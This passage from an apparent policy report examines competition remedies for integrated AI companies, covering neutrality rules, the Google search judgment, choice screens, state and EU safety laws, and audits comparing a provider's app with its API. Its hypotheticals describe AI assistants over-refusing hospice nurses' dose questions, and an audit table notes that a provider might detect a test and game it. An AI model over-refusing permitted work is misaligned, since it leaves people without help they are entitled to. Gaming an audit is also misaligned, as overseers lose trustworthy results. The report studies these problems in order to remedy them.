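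The assessor then looks for a less restrictive measure. The engineers change both assistants so that no medical information can leave the phone until the patient has seen the recipient's address and approved it. In a new test with volunteers playing the patients, the startup's assistant leaks the list three times and the phone maker's twice. The extra step takes a few seconds and still lets patients ask whether they can take ibuprofen with their other medicines.

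The refusal clearly fails the fourth question. If 30 leaks in 1,000 are unacceptable, 24 are hard to defend, yet the phone maker had left its own assistant running without a confirmation step. The phone maker could correct this by requiring the step for both assistants. It could also set a limit of, say, five leaks in 1,000 and suspend any assistant that exceeds the limit, including its own.

The refusal also fails the fifth, because the security team that ran the test reports to the executive in charge of the phone maker's assistant, who also hears appeals. An outside laboratory should repeat the test with new emails that neither company has seen. The phone maker can keep the emails secret so that attackers don't learn from them, but it should publish the method, the limit and both scores.

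The assessor should reject the refusal and accept the confirmation step. But if the startup's assistant still leaked the list 300 times in 1,000 after the change, while the phone maker's leaked it twice, the phone maker would be right to keep the startup out until the startup fixed the fault. The startup should then be able to submit a new version and have the laboratory test it within a few weeks.

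## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

Few remedies act on both of an integrated company's powers, so the assessor should start with the power the evidence has established and look for a remedy that acts on it.

| Remedy | Rivals' access | Diversity of AI behavior | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination duties | Protect developers that rent the provider's model | Little effect, as every app may get the same refusals | Little effect if the provider can still cut off dangerous customers |
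| Interoperability | Large gain where a phone or messaging app is the bottleneck | Grows if the new rivals use different models | Adds risk unless someone tests the rivals |
| Limits on default deals | Let phone and browser makers install rivals | Grows if those rivals use different models | Little direct effect |
| Choice screens | Small gain unless users already know a good rival | Usually small | Little direct effect |
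| Structural separation | Removes the owner's reason to favor its own product | None at first, as the same model keeps answering | May split safety staff and data between two companies |
| Disclosure of behavior rules | No direct effect | Helps developers choose among models that already differ | Exposes weak rules, but may help people get around strong ones |
| Rights to customize | No direct effect | Large gain for the behavior they cover | Depends on which rules stay fixed |
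| Safety duties in public law | May burden small companies | Set a common minimum and leave the rest open | Bind every provider they cover, whatever its market share |

The entries show the usual direction of each effect, and the details of an order can reverse them.

### Neutrality rules for model providers

American law made railroads, and later telegraph and telephone companies, serve their customers without discrimination. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to impose the same duty on foundation model providers. Under their proposal, a provider couldn't discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality, cut off a customer for competing with it, or slow rivals' apps but not its own. It also couldn't use its customers' data to copy their products. Congress or the states could pass such a rule. The EU's Digital Markets Act already contains similar prohibitions, but the European Commission recently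 decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

Much depends on how "unjust" is defined. When OpenAI gave Cursor notice, it cited broken contracts, but Cursor's new owner also competed with OpenAI. A regulator could seldom prove which reason mattered, so a workable rule might require the provider to name the breach, give the customer time to correct it, and show that it treats customers who don't compete with it the same way.

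Besanson's *The Inference Bottleneck* proposes more detailed duties under the name Neutral Inference. One of them, for restricted models such as Claude Mythos, came up in the discussion of safety reasons. The other three cover ordinary service:

- **Equal service.** A provider may not give its own apps materially better service than similar API customers get. It must publish response times, error rates and usage limits, and outsiders can test them. Differences due to abuse prevention, legal compliance or volume discounts are acceptable.
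- **Routing records.** When an assistant chooses a tool or service, the provider must keep a record of the eligible options, the one chosen, and any business relationship that affected eligibility. It may not systematically choose its own service when another is objectively better.
- **Fair terms.** Similar customers get fair and reasonable terms, and the provider may not punish those who also use other providers.

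Suppose a patient asks an assistant to order ibuprofen, and it picks a pharmacy its maker owns. A record of the choice might show that four pharmacies could deliver that day but the assistant considered only the two that paid a commission. Testing the assistant's answers could reveal that it favors certain pharmacies, but not why.

These duties would apply only if developers depend heavily on the service, the provider competes with them in several product lines, switching is expensive, and the provider has been shown to discriminate. For ordinary service, the last condition requires a measured quality gap above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Besanson concludes that Google and OpenAI meet all four conditions, but this is premature because it relies on the paper's faulty calculation of the gaps rather than on measurements.

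The thresholds also need work. Besanson suggests tolerating gaps of up to 0.10 or 0.15, so a gap of 0.12 could bring a provider under the rules and then count as acceptable. A regulator would also have to decide how many seconds of delay should count as equal to a gap of 0.10.

Neither proposal would do much about behavior that is the same in every customer's app. If a provider makes every app, including its own, refuse the hospice nurse's question, it has not discriminated against any customer.

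### The case for leaving integration alone

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center, warns against restricting integration before anyone has shown harm. ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* argues that AI differs from earlier platform markets because a person gains little from other people's use of the same model, new companies keep raising money, and the leaders' positions change quickly. ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic was about 86% in the year ending March 2025 and had fallen to about 65% in January 2026. Meta AI's share stayed below 1%, even though Meta had built it into WhatsApp. If integration helps weaker companies challenge the leader, banning it could protect the leader.

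Meta's figure may understate how many people use its assistant. If it counts visits to websites, as the ChatGPT figures appear to, it leaves out conversations inside WhatsApp, where integration would have its main effect.

ChatGPT's decline can also be read two ways, because Gemini was one of the main rivals taking traffic from it. ICLE sees this as a sign of healthy competition. The advocacy group Economic Liberties draws the opposite lesson in *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*. An assessor could separate the effect of better models from that of distribution by comparing Gemini's growth after a new release on phones that came with it installed and on phones that didn't.

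ICLE's point about uneven rules is stronger. The DMA applies to AI inside a designated service such as Google Search, but it may not reach a standalone assistant, however large it becomes. An authority could restrict Google's assistant while leaving ChatGPT free to favor OpenAI's own services. A rule based on what a product does and how many people rely on it would avoid this. ICLE still supports antitrust action against conduct that demonstrably excludes rivals, so it disagrees with the neutrality proposals mostly about what the law should assume before evidence is available.

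### When competition makes a product worse

A remedy can lower prices and still leave users worse off. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, analyze one provider and two competing firms that fine-tune its model, as two makers of legal software might. Each firm pays to prepare its own data, and the provider pays for the computing. More data makes the product better. The users' total benefit is

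CS = ½ Σ (1 + α + Vᵢ − pᵢ)²

where α is the product's quality without fine-tuning, Vᵢ is the amount of data that firm i uses, and pᵢ is its price.

Suppose α and V are both 1 and each firm charges 1.5. The expression in parentheses is 1.5 for each firm, and users' benefit is 2.25. Tougher price competition then cuts the price to 1.3. But firms now earn less from improving the product, so they cut their data to 0.7. The expression falls to 1.4 and the benefit to 1.96. Users are worse off because the benefit has fallen by 0.29 and the price by only 0.2.

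The provider partly offsets this by charging less for fine-tuning. Which effect is larger depends on the costs of computing (c_F) and data preparation (c_V). Qian and colleagues find that more price competition helps users only when c_F + 2c_V is above a threshold, so a policy that promotes it can stop working as computing gets cheaper. Computing subsidies are worth their cost only in the opposite case, when c_F + 2c_V is low. More competition on quality always helps users in this model, though it lowers the profits of the firms that build on the provider.

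Qian and colleagues have in mind rules such as showing the full price upfront or banning false claims about what an AI product can do. The provider they study has no rivals and no app of its own, so their results don't directly test neutrality rules. But the results are a reason to measure quality as well as price after any remedy, and to favor disclosures that let users compare quality, such as each health app's error rate on the same set of pharmacists' questions.

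### The Google search remedy

The US search case against Google is the most detailed attempt so far to design a remedy for an integrated AI company. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search text advertising through contracts that made it the default search engine. Those contracts covered half of all US searches.

*Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, September 2, 2025) sets out Mehta's remedy. Google may not sign exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It can't require a phone maker to install any of these as a condition of getting the Play Store, tie payment for one of them to the placement of another, or stop a partner from also offering a rival. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search index and user-interaction data,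 and sell them search results and text ads. A technical committee will help enforce the judgment, which lasts six years.

Mehta refused most of the stronger measures that the Justice Department and the states had requested:

| Request | Main reason for refusing it |
|---|---|
| A sale of Chrome, and possibly of Android later | Google hadn't used either one to impose the illegal restraints |
| A ban on paying for default placement | The loss of income could cripple some of Google's partners and harm consumers |
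| Choice screens | Courts shouldn't design products, and the screens would barely change market shares |
| A ban on self-preferencing | The court had never found Google's self-preferencing illegal, and AI rivals do the same |
| Bans on retaliation and circumvention | The wording was too vague |
| Notice of smaller acquisitions and partnerships | The violation involved no acquisition or joint venture |
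| More control for publishers over Google's use of their content | It had no connection to the violation |

Google objected that Gemini had played no part in the violation. Mehta included Gemini in the remedy because chatbots can answer many of the same questions as a search engine and might weaken Google's monopoly. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, had testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. The remedy in the *Microsoft* case had covered newer technologies for similar reasons.

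Mehta settled the details in December, in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The judgment covers an AI product if one of its main functions is to answer questions on a wide range of subjects from publicly available information. That includes Gemini but excludes AI features that serve other purposes in products such as Google Photos. OpenAI and similar companies can apply for Google's search data, but they must requalify every year by showing that they still plan to compete.

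Google wanted the ban on conditions to apply only to signed agreements. Mehta extended it to refusals, since Google could otherwise decline to license the Play Store to any phone maker that wouldn't install its search engine. Default deals must also end after one year. Google had proposed longer contracts with an annual right to leave, but its partners had tended to renew without seriously considering alternatives. Google also can't make its payments to Apple for being the default in one place, such as Siri, depend on being the default in another, such as Safari.

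Google may still favor Gemini in its own products. Mehta declined to stop it from making Gemini the main assistant in Chrome, pointing out that Meta distributes its AI through WhatsApp and xAI does so through X. The plaintiffs also failed to prove that AICore, the Android software that runs Google's small models on the phone, would shut rival models out of the phone's specialized chips. Mehta found that it did not, and that some phones already carried more than one company's model.

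This judgment lets a phone maker install ChatGPT beside Gemini without losing the Play Store, but it doesn't change Gemini's answers. If rival assistants rely on search results bought from Google, the answers people get might even become more alike.

Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice in January 2026 and asked the court to pause some of the remedies (Mulholland, 2026, *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*). Google argues that browser makers chose a single default to improve their products and remained free to promote rivals (MediaPost, *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*). The Justice Department and the states cross-appealed in February. In their July brief, they argue that Mehta made "one legal error" by refusing to ban payments (MLex, 2026, *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling*). Economic Liberties reports that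 they also want Google to sell Chrome.

Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports the states' objection that the payments let Google "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct." Mehta's worry about Google's partners is also reasonable, because some of them depend on its money. Gradually reducing the payments might address both concerns, but Mehta declined to order even a partial ban for lack of evidence.

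The DOJ and Google asked the appeals court to hear the search appeal as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, while Economic Liberties expected a hearing in early 2027. Meanwhile, the two sides disagree about how to carry out the remedy. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google says the enforcers' demands go further than the court intended.

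Breaking up a technology company has proved even harder. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts. In the latest, a Virginia judge ordered Google to open up its advertising technology but refused to split the business. An assessor who recommends separation in the United States should expect the courts to refuse it unless the ownership itself caused the violation.

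### What earlier remedies changed

European Android phones have offered a choice of search engines since 2020. A study cited in Mehta's September ruling found that these choice screens lowered Google's market share in Europe by 0.5% to 1.5%. An economist testifying for the plaintiffs expected choice screens to shift less than 1% of the US market. They can have a larger effect where people already like a rival. In Russia, Yandex gained considerable market share on Android phones after a 2017 settlement gave users a choice.

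In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues investigated the reasons through a field experiment with American desktop users. When they required Google users to choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. They paid other Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and 33% of those who accepted then preferred to keep it. When they changed people's default to Bing, many didn't change it back.

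The effort of choosing was therefore a small part of the problem. Many people had underestimated Bing, and others weren't paying attention to which search engine they used. In the researchers' model, a choice screen would lower Google's share by 1.3 percentage points and be worth about seven cents to each consumer. Correcting people's beliefs and removing all obstacles to choosing would raise Bing's share by 15 points.

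A choice screen that offers ChatGPT beside Gemini could have a larger effect than the search screens did, because far more people have tried ChatGPT than had given Bing a fair trial. A screen would probably do little for the health startup, whose name few people know. A two-week trial might help it more. An assessor should also be careful with a remedy that only changes the default, because people who stay with the new default may not have noticed the change.

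The *Google Shopping* case shows how a company can meet a target without restoring competition. After the 2017 decision, Google let rival price-comparison services bid for places in its shopping box. Suppose a rival earns $1 from each click but has to bid 85 cents to get it. Rivals could fill half the box and still pay Google most of what they earn there. A regulator would miss this problem if it counted only the places and didn't check rivals' profits after fees. The bidding did not end the dispute, as the July 2026 rulings against Google show.

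All this evidence is about which services people use. An assessor who also wants to know whether the answers people received became more varied has to test for that separately.

### Safety duties in public law

Safety legislation weakens the argument that only a dominant company can keep AI safe. If every large provider has the same legal duties, an authority can open a market to competition without relying on the winner to act responsibly voluntarily. Four laws impose such duties, but each leaves many of the decisions to the provider.

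The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers must document their models, inform firms that build on them of the models' capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack.

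A firm that modifies a model can become a provider itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is 10²⁵. The health startup's fine-tuning on a few thousand pharmacists' answers would fall far below that. A firm that exceeds the threshold is responsible only for its modification.

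California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the Illinois law the first state law to require them.

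| Law | Main duties of large providers | What it leaves to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation and information for developers; risk testing and incident reports for the largest models | How to reduce risks, and how the model answers ordinary questions |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | The framework's risk thresholds and safeguards |
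| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Much the same choices as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Much of the content of the framework that the auditor checks |

The state laws make a company's promises easier to enforce but don't require it to promise much. SB 53 lets a provider rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and it did not prevent the change. An auditor can catch a company that ignores its own framework but may pass one that follows a weak framework. To require more, a legislature has to set some of the limits itself.

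The four laws are compatible with a right to customize because none of them specifies how a model must answer a question about ibuprofen. The law can require every large provider to guard against its models helping with biological weapons and still let developers adjust how their apps discuss medicines. These laws also help an assessor respond to a company that excludes a rival on safety grounds. If the rival has the same legal duties, the company should have to explain why those duties aren't enough.

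### Testing a provider's product against its API

How well an equal-service rule works depends on how well compliance can be tested. Besanson proposes a test that uses matched pairs of requests, one sent through the provider's own app and the other through its API. For each pair, the auditor records response times, errors, and how much text the model can actually handle.

Averages can hide the problem. Suppose the health startup's auditor sends 1,000 pairs of requests. The median response takes 2.0 seconds in the provider's medical app and 2.1 seconds through the API, a difference no patient would notice. But the slowest 1% take at least 6 seconds in the app and at least 20 through the API. If the startup handles 50,000 questions a day, about 500 of them would take 20 seconds or more to answer. Since only ten responses in each group determine the 1% figure, the auditor should repeat the test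 over several months before relying on that figure.

Several ordinary differences between an app and an API can produce a gap like this:

| Possible cause | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The app stores answers to common questions | Use new questions that nobody has asked before |
| The app adds its own instructions or searches the web | Match these where possible, and report results with and without them |
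| The API customer has a cheaper plan or sends more requests | Compare customers with the same plan and volume |
| Abuse filters delay some API requests | Count delayed and blocked requests separately |
| The provider is short of computing power | Send both requests at once, at busy and quiet times |
| The app uses another version of the model | Record the version for every request |
| The provider recognizes the test and speeds it up | Compare the results with the logs of real customers |

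The auditor should leave some differences in place. If the provider's app can use a drug database that no API customer can buy, that access may be what the rule forbids. Besanson recommends deciding before the test which differences to remove and which to keep.

The auditor could make the result easier to interpret by adding a third group, an API customer that doesn't compete with the provider, such as an app that schedules hospital shifts. If the app's slowest responses also take 20 seconds, the API is slow for everyone. If they take 7 seconds, the provider has to explain why only its competitor gets slow responses.

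Equal speed says nothing about equal behavior, which needs its own audit.

### A closed phone and many models

Suppose a phone maker's assistant receives 95% of spoken health questions on its phones. In a test of 200 questions, it refuses 30%, while six rival assistants running on four unrelated models refuse 10% on average. The rivals can change models within weeks, but they can't respond to their own names or read a prescription in another app.

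The evidence suggests that the problem lies in the phone maker's control of the phone, so the authority should require it to open those functions and limit its default deals to a year. A certificate like the one for Android could address the security risk, provided that someone other than the phone maker decides appeals. A neutrality rule for model providers would add little, because the rivals can already choose among several providers.

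Six months after the phone maker opens the functions, the authority asks 500 volunteers to give the same spoken tasks to a rival assistant and to the phone maker's own. If the rival completes 91% of the tasks and the phone maker's assistant 93%, access is close to equal. If the rival completes 60%, it still lacks equal access in practice, even though the functions are formally open.

The authority should also not judge diversity by the average answer. Suppose the rivals' share of spoken questions rises from 5% to 20%. The overall refusal rate falls only from 29% to 26%, because most people keep the original assistant. But a patient who finds the original too cautious can now use another by saying its name, which is the change the remedy was meant to bring.

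### Open phones and one model

Now suppose that every phone allows every health assistant, but only one model is good enough for patients who take ten or more medicines. It catches 96% of dangerous drug interactions, and the next best catches 81%. The provider's own app and ten competing apps use it. All eleven apps refuse 35% of hospice nurses' questions about doses.

Opening the phones further would give the nurses more apps with the same refusals. Making the provider sell its own app would not remove the refusals either, since the buyer would presumably keep using the only good model. The authority should instead require the provider to give the ten competitors equal service, publish its rules on medical refusals, and let developers relax those rules for users whose professional licenses they have checked. The provider's safeguards against catastrophic misuse would stay fixed. Because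 fear of lawsuits may be the reason for the refusals, a developer that relaxes the rules should also accept responsibility for checking licenses properly.

The authority tests all the apps with the same 200 hospice questions before and after the change. The remedy is working if refusals fall to, say, 5% for verified nurses and stay at 35% for everyone else, and if pharmacists find no increase in dangerous errors. If refusals fall only in the provider's own app, the provider has kept the advantage for itself. If dangerous errors rise, the authority should narrow the right to the kinds of questions that the apps answer safely.

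The order should end once the bottleneck is gone. When a second model catches about as many interactions as the first, the authority should run the hospice questions on it as well. If the second model refuses far fewer of them, developers can get the behavior they need by switching. If it refuses just as many, the nurses still have no alternative, and the right to customize should remain in place.
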